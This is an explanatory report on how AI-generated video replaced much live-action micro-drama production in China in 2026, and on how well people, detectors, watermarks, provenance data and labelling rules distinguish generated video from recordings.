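ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, released its text-to-video model Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. By mid-March, studios could finish an AI drama in under five days, while a live-action one usually took 15 to 30, according to Caixin's *China's Short-Drama Makers Rush to Ride AI Boom as Production Costs Plunge* (2026). Wang Benzhi, a production manager who was due to start a new job after the Lunar New Year, told Ma that his new employer kept postponing his first day and then stopped making live-action dramas. Ma found two crews filming at a studio base in Xi'an where seven or eight had often filmed at once in 2025.

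The Netcasting Services Association counted about 128,000 new micro-dramas in the first quarter. About 122,000 of them, or 95%, were AI-made, and the other 6,000 were live action. The regulator's figures imply that China released roughly 32,000 micro-dramas of all kinds in 2025, or 8,000 a quarter, so live-action releases were about a quarter below that average. Almost all of the change in the share came from the added AI titles.

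Later counts differ. *The rise of AI-generated micro-dramas* (闫, 2026) gives the association's second-quarter figures. People's Daily's *China backs live-action dramas as AI-made micro-dramas dominate releases* (2026) gives the regulator's figures for January to August, and Xinhua's *China's AI short-drama boom* (2026) gives the regulator's figures for January to October.

| Period in 2026 | Counted by | New titles | AI-made |
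|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Industry association | 128,000 | 95% |
| April to June | Industry association | 239,000 | 64% |
| January to August | Regulator | 430,000 | over 90% |
| January to October | Regulator | 550,000 | over 94% |

The association counted 86,000 live-action titles in the second quarter, but the regulator counted fewer than 43,000 in the first eight months of the year, so they can't be counting the same thing. The association may have included older live-action shows that producers had uploaded again or placed on another platform. According to 金羊网's *微短剧二季度成绩单* (2026), the association presents its figures as a marked recovery in live action, with twice as many releases in May as in April. But on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, new live-action titles were falling in the same months.

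The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that AI productions made up 38% of the top 100 dramas in January 2026, up from 7% a year earlier. AI's share of all releases can be much higher than its share of hits, because most AI titles find almost no viewers. Some totals presented as national also cover only one platform. A developer told Australia's ABC, in a report republished as ChinaTechNews' *AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head* (2026), that China had made 220,000 AI dramas in the first half of the year. The analytics firm DataEye counted almost exactly that number on Douyin alone.

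### How far did filming fall?

The largest estimated drop, 70 to 80% in monthly live-action production, comes from an executive in Xi'an. It appears in a digest that Caixin labels as AI-generated, and the digest's timeline lists three events about Ukraine and none about micro-dramas. However, the digest's release figures match the association's, and other reporters confirm much of its information on costs and ByteDance's payments. The executive's estimate still needs to be checked against measurements.

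刘 gives Hengdian's own totals and DataEye's count of new live-action titles on Douyin. *杨紫吐槽“横店坏马多”，背后真相更扎心* (2026), from the business site Huxiu (虎嗅), gives the number of crews shooting at one time.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews received in Hengdian, monthly average | 335 (2025) | 300 (January to May 2026) | −10% |
| Micro-drama crews shooting in Hengdian | 150 (August 2025) | 33 (May 2026) | −78% |
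| New live-action titles on Douyin in a month | 5,161 (February 2026) | over 1,000 (June 2026) | up to −80% |

Hengdian's total for January to May 2026 was 1,499 crews, which news reports describe as at least 50% fewer than in the same months of 2025. That would require about 3,000 of the 4,016 crews in 2025 to have arrived by the end of May, leaving about 1,000 for the other seven months, which included the August peak. The totals may count different kinds of crew. The 2026 average also includes January, before the slump. The other two measures compare a busy month with a very quiet one, so they probably exaggerate the fall over a whole year.

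Releases also lag behind filming. DataEye's Liu Zun told 刘 that some of the live-action shows released in April and May had been filmed earlier, so June is the first month that clearly reflects what producers did in the spring. At its lowest point, filming at the main bases probably fell by more than half, and the executive's figure of 70 to 80% is plausible. Work had not recovered by November, when a director in Hengdian said there were 60 to 70% fewer crews than in 2025.

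### The cost of a minute

Producers switched to AI because it cost much less. In 2025, according to Caixin, a typical live-action micro-drama cost 300,000 to 400,000 yuan and took a crew of nearly 40, a week of preparation and three to five days of shooting. The head of a company in Xi'an told Ma that an 80-episode series cost more than 400,000 yuan in live action, over 300,000 of which went to actors, and just over 100,000 with AI. Some AI titles now cost less than 20,000 yuan.

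Estimates of the cost of an AI drama range from about a quarter to a twentieth of the live-action cost, and much of the difference depends on the quality the producer wants. Caixin's cheapest example is a 100-minute drama made for under 20,000 yuan, or less than 200 yuan a minute. *Guixu*, a science-fiction series that reached 100 million views, cost about 2,000 yuan a minute in computing alone. Its creator worked by himself and had no film training. Xinhua reports that a comparable live-action disaster or science-fiction production could cost up to 100 times more, which helps explain why AI generators suit fantasy and time travel better than cheap office romances, which don't need expensive sets.

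Most of the money for AI-made dramas goes on computing. 嗅态 (2026), in *郑州与横店之间*, a report from production companies in several cities, puts the cost of generation at about 60 yuan a minute. On a budget of 200 yuan a minute, a producer can afford about three attempts at each shot and has almost nothing left for wages. Staff call the repeated attempts "drawing cards", because the same settings can give a different picture each time. 千龙网's *AI微短剧占比达95%！从横店遇冷看产业变局* (2026) describes companies that tried AI, found that the cost of rejected shots wiped out the savings, and went back to filming 90% of each new show.

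Competition has removed much of the remaining margin. According to Caixin's digest, contract prices fell from 800–1,000 yuan a minute to 200. The pseudonymous 旭日东升6831 (2026), in *从横店狂飙到好莱坞，短剧产业正在换一种活法*, reports that an AI drama can cost 30,000 to 50,000 yuan to make, while platforms pay 10,000 to 20,000 for it. At those prices, a producer can survive only by spending far less than competitors or by having a hit.

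### ByteDance on both sides of the sale

ByteDance owns Seedance and sells access to it through its cloud business. It also owns the novel-reading app that supplies many of the stories, the two main apps for watching the shows (Douyin and the dedicated app Hongguo), and the advertising system producers use to attract viewers. In October 2026, according to TechNode's *ByteDance launches AI studio for short-drama production* (2026), ByteDance added a tool for making shows from script to finished video. A small producer may now pay ByteDance to generate a show, pay again to promote it, and depend on ByteDance for a share of the revenue.

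Hongguo had also financed much of the live-action boom. In 2025 it paid production companies 200,000 to 350,000 yuan a title up front, enough to cover most of an ordinary budget, and shared revenue with them afterwards. In late February 2026, the month Seedance 2.0 came out, it cancelled these guaranteed payments for mid-sized live-action companies. Producers in Zhengzhou gave 嗅态 a similar account, and said a live-action show with a popularity score of 50 million on the app had earned 1 to 1.5 million yuan under the old terms but 400,000 to 600,000 under the new ones.

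That cut could have stopped many shoots even without AI video generators. Live-action budgets had risen steeply during the boom. Zhang Pengfei, a partner in a Zhengzhou company, told 嗅态 that his had gone from 200,000 yuan to between 1.2 and 1.5 million as actors and equipment suppliers raised their prices. A show that cost 1.2 million yuan and scored 50 million would roughly have broken even before the cut, but would lose at least 600,000 yuan under the new terms.

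ByteDance had its own reasons to spend less. According to Caixin's digest, an internal review judged the incentives too broad, and the company set a higher profit target for 2026. But AI shows also made the cut much less risky for Hongguo, which no longer needed to finance live-action companies to keep its catalogue full. They drew viewers away from live-action shows as well. A director told 刘 that almost any live-action show on Hongguo scored 40 million in 2025, roughly what a mid-budget show needs to recover its costs, and that few reach that score now.

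In *China reiterates support for live-action micro-dramas, vows to regulate AI productions* (Jiang, 2026), the actor Yin Jiaxuan also blames a wider fall in investment across film and television. Local governments have supported AI production. Shanghai subsidises micro-drama companies that rent computing power or call AI models (上海市文化和旅游局, *上海市加快推进人工智能赋能微短剧高质量发展的若干措施*), and parts of Beijing hand out computing vouchers. AI dramas already made up 38% of the top 100 in January, before the new model came out.

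Los Angeles offers a rough test of the model's effect, because Hongguo's payments to companies in China should have had little direct effect on shoots there. 旭日东升6831 reports that the number of micro-dramas starting production in the city fell from 30 or 40 a month to about eight, as steep a drop as the worst estimates for China. This is one writer's figure, and a shared shortage of money could have contributed, since Chinese companies make many of the shows in both places. Still, the drop is hard to explain without cheap AI video.

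Nobody has measured how much of the fall each cause explains. Hongguo's decision probably explains much of the fall's speed, because it hit hundreds of producers at once, just as they were planning their year. The low cost of AI shows better explains why the work did not come back when some of the support did. Hongguo introduced new support for live action in the spring, and filming picked up slightly from May, mainly on expensive productions and on very cheap ones of about 200,000 yuan.

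The regulator has since taken the same side. In September an official of the National Radio and Television Administration called live-action dramas "the mainstay of quality productions" and promised financial support and dedicated sections on the platforms. By late November the major platforms had set up funds for high-quality live action, according to People's Daily's *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality* (2026). That month the regulator also began a two-month campaign against shoddy and formulaic shows. But AI-made dramas still accounted for over 94% of releases from January to October.

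### Newcomers and hits

*Armed into the Song Dynasty*, about a modern army unit stranded in the eleventh century, has passed 4 billion views since August. Its six makers include a former ride-hailing driver and a former delivery worker. The lead planner, who is 54, started teaching himself AI video in March. The maker of another popular series told a Chinese outlet that he was an office worker in foreign trade with a civil engineering background. He now earns several times his office salary. Few of these people could have made a live-action serial, so the wider access that Woodbridge predicted has happened here, at least for some.

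The odds of making a profit are poor, though. 杨 (2026), in *AI短剧半年规模超220亿 产业爆发重塑内容生产逻辑*, cites DataEye figures showing that 221,900 new AI titles appeared on Douyin in the first half of 2026, of which 1,055, or 0.48%, passed 100 million views. Only 1.3% reached 50 million, which DataEye treats as the break-even point, and Xinhua concludes that the other 98.7% lost money. That is probably too harsh, because a show that cost 20,000 yuan needs far fewer views to break even than one that cost 200,000. But cheap shows also face faster copying. A producer told Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Short Drama Boom Could End in Losses for 99% of Newcomers*, that rivals used to need at least half a month to copy a successful show and can now do it in a day or two.

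Even Li Liang, a vice president of ByteDance's Douyin group, warned creators in November against rushing into AI dramas, according to *Hongguo is booming. What does that mean for Douyin?* (Lucia, 2026).

Some film workers have moved into AI drama production. Editors found the change fairly easy, while camera and lighting teams who tried it often gave up because they worked too slowly, 嗅态 reports. Sixth Tone's *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One* (2026) describes former animators, cinematographers and visual effects artists helping to build systems that script, generate and revise dramas. Their work shrinks later crews further. According to Caixin's digest, one kind of animated drama needed six people in early 2026 and one person three months later, and companies in Hangzhou hire new graduates for the work at 5,000 yuan a month before tax.

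The industry probably employs people for fewer days than in 2025, and pays many of them less. The number of AI titles is huge, but probably not large enough to make up for their smaller crews. By a rough estimate, ten months of micro-drama production at the 2025 rate took about 31 million days of work. If live-action work halved, about 15 million of those days were lost. To replace them, each of the roughly 517,000 AI titles released from January to October would have to use 30 days of work, or ten people for three days. Some teams are that large, but a one-person company that finishes a show in a week uses only seven days.

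### Actors and crews

嗅态 found actors whose day rate had dropped from 1,500 yuan to 800 and who worked only four or five days a month between March and May. They would earn 3,200 to 4,000 yuan a month at that rate, and actors in Hengdian also have to pay rent. Extras in modern-dress shows earned 90 yuan a day by June, according to 虎嗅. Jiang Yichen, a director, told 刘 that his day rate had fallen from 5,000–6,000 yuan to 2,000–3,000. He said he had shot about ten dramas by November, after making as many as three a month in 2025.

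Companies shrank too. Deyu, which made more than 400 live-action dramas and took in about 160 million yuan in 2025, went from over 200 employees to around 30. In July, 虎嗅's *短剧演员大撤退* (2026) reported that one leading company had released more than 100 of the actors it signed the year before. The best-known performers suffered less. Their acting fees dropped sharply, but brands signed more than 40 endorsement deals with micro-drama actors by the end of May, almost twice the total for 2025.

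Many others left the trade. *霸总”摆摊卖菜，群演改卖凉皮，“家主”回家带孙子* (肖, 2026) describes Xu Peng, a drama academy graduate who used to play rich young executives and now sells his grandfather's vegetables at a market. It also describes an extra who now sells cold noodles and a man who used to play family patriarchs and has gone home to look after his grandson. A Hengdian producer opened a dumpling restaurant. Oksana, a 26-year-old actress, told the ABC that her work had all but disappeared. She falls asleep to AI dramas and says she is "obsessed" with them. There is no count of the people who left or record of their ages, so it isn't clear whether older crew have found it harder than younger crew to move into the new jobs.

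Companies that are hiring fewer actors still want to use their faces. They offer 100 to 1,500 yuan for permanent rights to a person's likeness, according to 千龙网, and use the likenesses to build a library of digital performers. The highest offer equals one or two days' pay on set in 2025.

### Would it happen elsewhere?

Several features made micro-dramas unusually easy to replace. Each episode lasts only a minute or two, so a character's face has to stay the same only for that long, and the plots follow well-tested formulas. Viewers seem fairly indifferent to how the shows are made. The director Qingge Gao told the American programme *Today* that "most of them don't care", according to PetaPixel's *AI is Killing Off Chinese Microdramas*. Almost all actors and crew worked from one short shoot to the next, so producers could stop hiring within weeks. A single company owned a leading video generator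 and the largest outlet for micro-dramas, and had paid for much of the filming.

Work on longer productions has held up better. *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, which its producer calls China's first AI feature film for cinemas, opened on 23 October and had earned only 1.8 million yuan by 11 November. Xinhua lists changing faces, shifting backgrounds and gaps in the plot among the faults that break a viewer's immersion, and these are much harder to hide over two hours. One film's low earnings don't prove that audiences will reject the next, however, and the producer is already making another.

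Micro-dramas are spreading abroad, and AI-generated ones are cheap to export. Spending on TikTok to promote them in North America was more than ten times as high in May as at the start of the year, according to 杨. Li Ruoqie, who runs a Chinese production company, told People's Daily that his team entered the North American market in May and that one of its AI dramas, about vampires, had passed 15 million views. This growth and the fall in Los Angeles shoots suggest that actors in American micro-dramas are already at risk of losing work. Television and film producers hire under longer contracts and, in the United States, partly under union agreements, so any similar loss there would probably come more slowly. Advertising and corporate video look more vulnerable because they are also short and clients commission them one job at a time.

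## Can people tell generated video from recordings?

People do only slightly better than guessing. In the largest recent test, viewers judged short clips correctly 62.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Mistaking a generated micro-drama for a filmed one does little harm, but the mistake is more harmful when the clip seems to show a politician taking a bribe or a flood in the viewer's own town.

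### Tests on viewers

In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 973 American adults in November 2025. They used Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney to generate clips of everyday health, environmental and entertainment scenes, and matched each clip with a recording on the same topic. Each participant watched nine generated clips and nine recordings, all without sound, and never saw both versions of a topic. After each clip, participants said whether AI or a person had made it, how sure they were, and how likely they would be to share it.

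Participants correctly identified 61.5% of the generated clips and 63.5% of the recordings. Individual scores ran from 22% to 100%, but much of that range was luck. With only 18 clips, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and the actual one was about 14. The best quarter of participants averaged 82% but would probably do worse on a second set.

On average, participants predicted their scores almost exactly but overestimated their rank among other people by about 13 percentile points. The weakest quarter expected to get 59% right and got 45%, while the strongest quarter expected only 64%. Luck exaggerates this pattern, though expectations clearly varied much less than results. Older participants did worse than younger ones without expecting to. People who were too sure of their judgments were more willing to share clips they took for recordings and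 less willing to share those they took for AI. This is a correlation, and it is based on what participants said they would share.

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, ran a smaller test that compared clips made in different ways. They showed 36 silent clips of 8 to 12 seconds, half of them recordings, to 87 people with no professional experience of AI, computer graphics or video. Viewers could replay each clip as often as they liked, and they were right 60% of the time overall.

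| Type of clip | Generator | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | none | 64% |
| Still image turned into a video | LTX Video | 79% |
| Real clip extended beyond the edges of its frame | Wan VACE | 49% |
| Video made from a text description | Veo 3 | 43% |

Viewers took the Veo 3 clips for real 57% of the time, not much less often than the real clips. The test can't separate the effect of the method from that of the generator, because each method used a different generator and contributed only six clips. Viewers called slightly under half of all the clips AI, and exactly half were, so the averages don't support Sarfraz and colleagues' conclusion that viewers tended to suspect AI. Nature footage was an exception, since viewers recognized only about 48% of the real nature clips as real.

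Both teams chose convincing clips. Xue and colleagues screened theirs for realism, tested 58 candidates on 100 other people, and kept 42. Sarfraz and colleagues kept the best of several attempts at each clip. Anyone who wants to deceive people would do the same, so the results are a fair guide to how well people detect careful fakes. The average generated clip in a social media feed is probably easier to spot. But fakes may be harder to spot in practice than in these studies, because participants knew they were looking for fakes, most people scrolling through a feed are not looking for them, and the generators have improved since 2025.

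Neither team played sound, which today's generators produce along with the picture. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) reports that people detected deepfakes of public figures better when they combined several kinds of cue. A familiar politician's voice might reveal that a clip is fake if the accent is wrong, or make the clip more convincing if the accent is right.

### What viewers look at

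Shen, Bhatta and colleagues (2025), in *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms*, studied how people judge clips without a researcher prompting them. They collected 254 comments on 41 videos from Sora, OpenAI's app for generated videos, which has since closed. Each video had at least ten comments, and two researchers sorted the collected comments into themes.

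Many commenters checked light, movement and physics, praising the way water splashed or a shadow moved as the camera panned and pointing out mistakes, as in "Ducks don't have hands." Others forgot for a moment that they were watching generated video, although the app showed nothing else. Some worried that people outside the app would be fooled, such as a mother who would "totally fall for this". Users also doubted whether other commenters were real, and one was "convinced all of these comments are bots".

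Shen and colleagues interpret this attention to physics as an emerging skill, but they didn't test whether the commenters' judgments were right. One commenter called a reflection on a floor "too real to be AI", but the video was on Sora, so the commenter was either wrong or joking. Physical mistakes are also among the faults that developers are working hardest to remove, so viewers who rely on them will be fooled more often as generators improve.

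A sample of 254 comments can show that people judge clips in these ways and suggest what to test next, but not how common any of this is, including how many users forgot that a clip was generated. The researchers collected about six comments per video, looked for threads with plenty of discussion, and left out very short comments and anything not in English. People who comment may also differ from the much larger number who only watch.

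### Does training help?

The clearest results on training come from still images. Training helped intelligence analysts tell real images from generated ones, according to *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026). The same paper describes an earlier comparison of five kinds of lesson, in which pointing out the typical faults in images made by diffusion models worked best.

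Training people to spot fakes often makes them doubt real images too. Suppose someone looks at 100 fakes and 100 photographs, and calls 50 of the fakes and 40 of the photographs fake. They judge 110 of the 200 images correctly. After an alarming lesson, they might call 70 of the fakes and 60 of the photographs fake. They catch more fakes but still judge only 110 images correctly. To improve accuracy, training has to increase suspicion of fakes more than suspicion of real images.

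Results for video are less encouraging. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which educational warnings about deepfakes did not make people harder to fool but did make them distrust genuine videos. Lessons about particular faults also go out of date, because newer generators may not have those faults.

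### When viewers know that a video is fake

A deepfake can influence people even after they have been told it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky tested this in three experiments with 673 people. In the first two, Americans watched a one-minute clip in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seemed to have been secretly filmed in a bar admitting that he took a bribe. One version was a deepfake made by swapping one actor's face for another's, one was real, and a control version had slot machine noise drowning out the incriminating words. Participants rated Carter's guilt from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 for "impossible to say", and explained their answer.

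The sensible answer after a deepfake is "impossible to say", because a fabricated confession is not evidence. In the first experiment, 75 people saw the deepfake after a warning that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Their average rating was 0.87, against −0.40 in the control group. Some 53% judged Carter guilty because of the video, against 12% of the control group. Of the 52 people who accepted that the video was fake, 54% still relied on it.

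The second experiment added a general warning that said only that deepfake videos exist. The third, with British participants, used a different story and newer technology. A generative AI tool produced a video of a vegan influencer confessing that somebody had seen her eat meat. This table gives the share of participants who judged the person guilty because of the video.

| Experiment and video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
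|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Bribe, real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Meat, deepfake | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% |
| Meat, real | 83.3% | not tested | 78.9% |

Specific warnings helped considerably, but about half of the people who received one still relied on the fake. The general warning didn't make people more likely to think the video they saw was a deepfake, but it lowered their ratings of Carter's guilt even when the video was real. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings.

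The main objection to these experiments is that everything in them was fictional. Some participants may have answered questions about Carter as they would about a film villain, who is guilty in the story even though viewers know an actor played him. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Most groups in the second and third experiments were also small, with 34 to 60 people.

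*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) is a larger follow-up that deals with the second problem and part of the first. It reports two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. Everyone first read a case file about a fictional hit-and-run crash, including statements from a witness and a local politician. Most then watched a deepfake in which another witness named the politician as the driver, while the control group only read the file. Warned participants again rated the politician less guilty than unwarned ones did, but more guilty than the control group did.

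Spearing and colleagues also tried to discredit the witness. In one version of the second experiment, a narrator introduced her as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions, and in another as a respected doctor. A warning and a bad reputation together removed only about half of the video's effect. People may keep believing the accusation because they want a complete account of the event, and without it they have no idea who was driving. The warning may also have left room for doubt by saying that the content was "likely to be false". On the other hand, it stayed on screen for at least five seconds, and a small label in a feed is much easier to miss.

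Political reputations seem to suffer in the same way. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study in *Communication Research* in which deepfakes reduced support for the candidates they targeted, even among viewers who suspected a fake. Fact-checks did not repair all of the damage, so a label helps the person shown in a deepfake but doesn't fully restore their reputation.

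### The liar's dividend

As fakes become more convincing, people caught on a real recording can more plausibly say that it is fake, an advantage called the liar's dividend. Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments give a rough idea of its size, because some participants saw a real video after a false warning that it was a deepfake. In the bribe story, the share who judged Carter guilty because of the video fell by 24 percentage points, and in the meat story by only 4. The groups are too small to say which figure is closer to the truth. The warning also seemed to come from a platform, and people might be less ready to believe the same claim from the accused.

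Politicians in Sudan have already tried to dismiss recordings as AI-generated. In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2025) studied public reactions to disputed recordings from the war that began there in April 2023. In June 2023, somebody leaked a recording of the politician Mubarak Ardol talking with two other men. Ardol said in July that it was made with AI, but later investigations showed that it was authentic. Mohamed sorted the 105 most-liked comments on Ardol's statement and found that 91.4% distrusted it and 1.9% believed it. Commenters often based their judgement on Ardol's reputation. Many also argued that AI could not have produced the recording's local slang and overlapping voices.

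That argument made sense in 2023, but it is much weaker now that generators can produce whole clips with dialogue. More people may believe a politician who makes Ardol's claim today.

Mohamed also studied a voice recording that Sudanese fact-checkers found to be AI-generated. An Israeli presenter posted it in March 2024, and in it the head of Sudan's army seemed to order attacks on civilians. Of the 106 most-liked comments, 82.1% distrusted the post and 9.4% trusted it. Only about a tenth of the reasons that commenters gave had to do with AI, while more than a third concerned the presenter and his motives. Some people accepted the recording as real and defended what the general seemed to say in it. Commenters were mostly judging the politics of the post rather than detecting AI, so a fake that suited their side could have fooled them.

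In the third case, supporters of the army claimed early in the war that Hemedti, the leader of the rival paramilitary force, was dead and that any footage of him alive was made with AI. The fact-checkers surveyed 378 people who had since seen a video of him. About 53% believed it was real, and the rest distrusted it or were unsure. Unlike Ardol, the people who dismissed the evidence were not protecting themselves, and many of them wanted Hemedti dead.

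These cases show how the liar's dividend works, but not how large it usually is. The most-liked comments on X come from committed people, and Mohamed had to infer their beliefs from what they wrote. The study's plan also included a post with an authentic recording for comparison, but the paper gives no result for it. The Ardol recording and the general's recording were both audio, and people may react differently to video.

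### Automated detection

An automated detector is usually a neural network trained on many recordings and generated clips to pick up small statistical differences between them, such as traces in fine texture or slight unevenness from one frame to the next. It gives each new clip a score, and whoever runs it decides how high the score must be to raise an alarm. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real clips. Detectors tend to do worse on clips from generators released after their training and on clips that a platform has compressed.

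*FakeParts* (2025) describes an August 2025 test in which 80 people judged 20 clips each. Half of the clips were real, and AI had made or altered the rest. The participants got 75.3% right, more than any detector the researchers tried. They did better than Xue and colleagues' participants partly because some clips had obvious changes of style. Subtle changes, such as replacing one part of the picture, were much harder to notice. Both detectors and generators have advanced since then.

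Even a good detector produces many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose one catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real clips, and a platform runs it on a million clips, of which 1%, or 10,000, are fake. The detector catches 9,000 of them. It also flags 5% of the 990,000 real clips, which is 49,500. Of its 58,500 alarms, only 9,000 are right, or about 15%. If half of the million clips are fake, the same detector raises 450,000 correct alarms and 25,000 false ones, and about 95% of its alarms are right. In general,

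share of alarms that are right = p·c / (p·c + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of clips that are fake, c the share of fakes that the detector catches, and f the share of real clips that it wrongly flags.

Clips that pass the detector become less trustworthy as fakes become more common. If 1% of all clips are fake, about one in 940 of those that pass is fake, but if half of all clips are fake, the share rises to nearly one in ten.

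A platform can make a larger share of its alarms correct by reducing false ones. In the first case, if the detector flagged only 0.5% of real clips, about 65% of the clips it flagged would be fake. The same software is more useful in a newsroom that checks only clips it already has reason to doubt than across a whole platform, because a larger share of those clips are fake.

The same arithmetic applies to human judgments. Participants in Xue and colleagues' study called 61.5% of generated clips and 36.5% of recordings AI. If people were equally suspicious of a feed in which 1% of clips were generated, fewer than 2% of the clips they called AI would actually be generated. People scrolling through a feed are probably less suspicious than people taking a test.

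### Watermarks

A watermark reduces much of this guesswork because the generator marks its own output. The simplest kind is a visible logo, which anyone can crop out, blur or paint over. One Sora user predicted that "someone removes the watermark and people will think it's real".

A hidden watermark is harder to remove. In a basic version, software uses a secret key to produce a random pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel, and adds it faintly to the frame:

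marked pixel = original pixel + α × pattern

If the mark's strength, α, is 1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, nobody will see the difference. To check a frame, the software multiplies each pixel by the pattern's value at that position and averages the results. The average is close to 0 in an unmarked frame, because the pluses and minuses nearly cancel, and close to α in a marked one. A 1280 by 720 frame has 921,600 pixels. If brightness typically varies by about 50 levels, the random error in the average is 50/√921,600, or about 0.05, so a mark with a strength of 1 is about twenty times the error.

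A basic watermark breaks easily. Cropping or resizing the picture moves the pixels out of line with the watermark's pattern, and compression throws out the faint detail that holds the mark. Google's SynthID and similar systems use neural networks to write and read the mark so that it survives ordinary editing.

Determined users can still remove many marks. They can film a screen, or run the clip through another generator that redraws every frame. If a model has open weights, they can delete the part of the program that adds the mark. Each company's checking tool also generally finds only that company's watermark. A missing mark is therefore no evidence that a clip is real, although a detected mark is good evidence that it came from a particular generator. Somebody could also discredit a genuine recording by passing it through an AI editing tool that changes almost nothing but adds its watermark.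 A watermark in video frames also does not carry over to 3D assets that the same company exports.

### Provenance data

Provenance data record where a file came from, so they can help show that a recording is real or that a video was generated. The best-known industry standard is Content Credentials. When a camera or generator produces a clip, its software writes a short record with details such as the device or program and the time. It then calculates a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the file, and signs the record and the hash with a secret digital key that belongs to the maker of the camera or program. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed entry for each change.

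A viewer's software checks the file by recalculating the hash and comparing it with the signed one. If they match and the signature is valid, the file hasn't changed since the last entry. If somebody has altered the picture without adding an entry, the hashes differ and the check fails.

Provenance data are easier to lose than a hidden watermark because they are stored alongside the picture, not in it. A platform that compresses an upload may discard them, and a screen recording creates a new file without them. Most old recordings also lack provenance data, so viewers can't treat their absence as suspicious. Even valid provenance data don't prove that a scene was real, because a camera pointed at a television will sign a recording of whatever is on the screen.

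Even so, provenance data would have helped in a case like Ardol's if the phone that recorded the conversation had signed the file. An investigator could then have shown that the file came from a phone and that nobody had changed it.

### Labels on platforms

Most viewers learn that a video has a watermark or provenance data only if a platform reads it and displays a label. Platforms can also run a detector or ask users to declare AI content when they upload it. Detectors make the mistakes described above, and users who intend to deceive won't declare anything.

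Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, examined the published rules of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. Of these, 27 had explicit rules about AI content. Eighteen required or encouraged users to disclose AI content, or labelled it automatically. Only nine defined AI content or related terms. TikTok's definition covers images, video and audio that AI has generated or modified, while the Japanese art site Pixiv's covers work in which AI did all or most of the production. A creator who uses AI to change the background of a clip could therefore need a label on one site but not on another.

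Published rules don't show how often labels appear, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that platforms may not do what they claim. Auditors can test this by uploading marked clips or reporting banned ones and recording what the platform does. Gao and colleagues cite one audit of X, which tested user reports rather than labels and found that the site's reporting system dealt inadequately with sexual deepfakes made without the subject's consent.

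### The EU's marking rules

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act turns some of these practices into legal duties for providers, who develop generators, and deployers, who use them in their work. Providers must mark generated audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read. Deployers who publish a deepfake must disclose that AI generated or manipulated it. The Act defines deepfakes more broadly than usual, including realistic fakes of places, objects and events. Works that are obviously artistic, satirical or fictional need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil them.

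The EU's duties to label AI-generated content now apply, but news reports give two starting dates. In late July, Constantin (2026), in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, wrote that the duties would bind providers and deployers from 2 August 2026. BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today*, a short news item, gives 2 December. The most likely explanation is a grace period. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that generators on the market before August get extra time to add machine-readable marks. If the final rules followed that approach, new generators have had to comply since August and older ones since the beginning of December.

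The rules leave out many of the people who are likely to cause harm. Someone who makes a deepfake for personal, non-professional reasons is not a deployer under the Act and has no duty under Article 50 to disclose it. The file should still contain the provider's mark, unless that person used an open-weights model and removed the marking step. Article 50 also doesn't require social media platforms to read the marks or show them to viewers. A company can therefore comply by adding an invisible signal to a clip, and the people who watch it may still see no label.

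## What counts as authentic in a generated virtual world?

A virtual world can mislead its visitors even when they know it is artificial. Rules about labelling video are based on the possibility that someone might mistake a clip for a recording, but few people make that mistake about a video game, because virtual worlds were artificial long before AI could generate them. Visitors can still be misled about who made a world, what it represents and whom they meet there. For example, a museum might let people use headsets to walk along the platform of an old railway station. The museum may credit an artist with benches that an AI generator made, and the station may not resemble any that existed. Visitors may not know whether the stationmaster who greets them is a member of staff, a stranger or a piece of software. Two visitors may also see different stations and only find out if they compare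 notes afterwards.

Authenticity in a virtual world can refer to who made the assets, whether the scene is faithful to a real place or event, whether the people present are who they seem, and whether visitors share the same world. A fantasy game that artists modelled by hand doesn't depict a real place, but its players can still meet impostors.

### Who made the objects?

Game stores have the most developed rules on the origin of assets. Valve, which runs Steam, the largest store for PC games, has required developers since January 2024 to declare their use of generative AI before release. Its *Content Survey* separates pre-generated content, made with the help of AI tools during development, from live-generated content, which AI tools make while somebody is playing. Valve reviews pre-generated content like any other content. Developers who use live generation must also describe the guardrails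 that stop the AI from producing illegal material. Valve does not accept games that generate explicit sexual content live, because it considers the legal risks and the risks to customers too great.

Valve's original disclosure rule covered code as well as art and sound. Valve reworded the form in January 2026, and PC Gamer reports that it no longer focuses on "efficiency gains" from AI-powered development tools. Developers must still declare generated content in the game, on its store page and in its marketing, according to GosuGamers. They therefore no longer have to declare that they wrote code with an AI assistant, but they must declare a generated picture even if it appears only on the store page.

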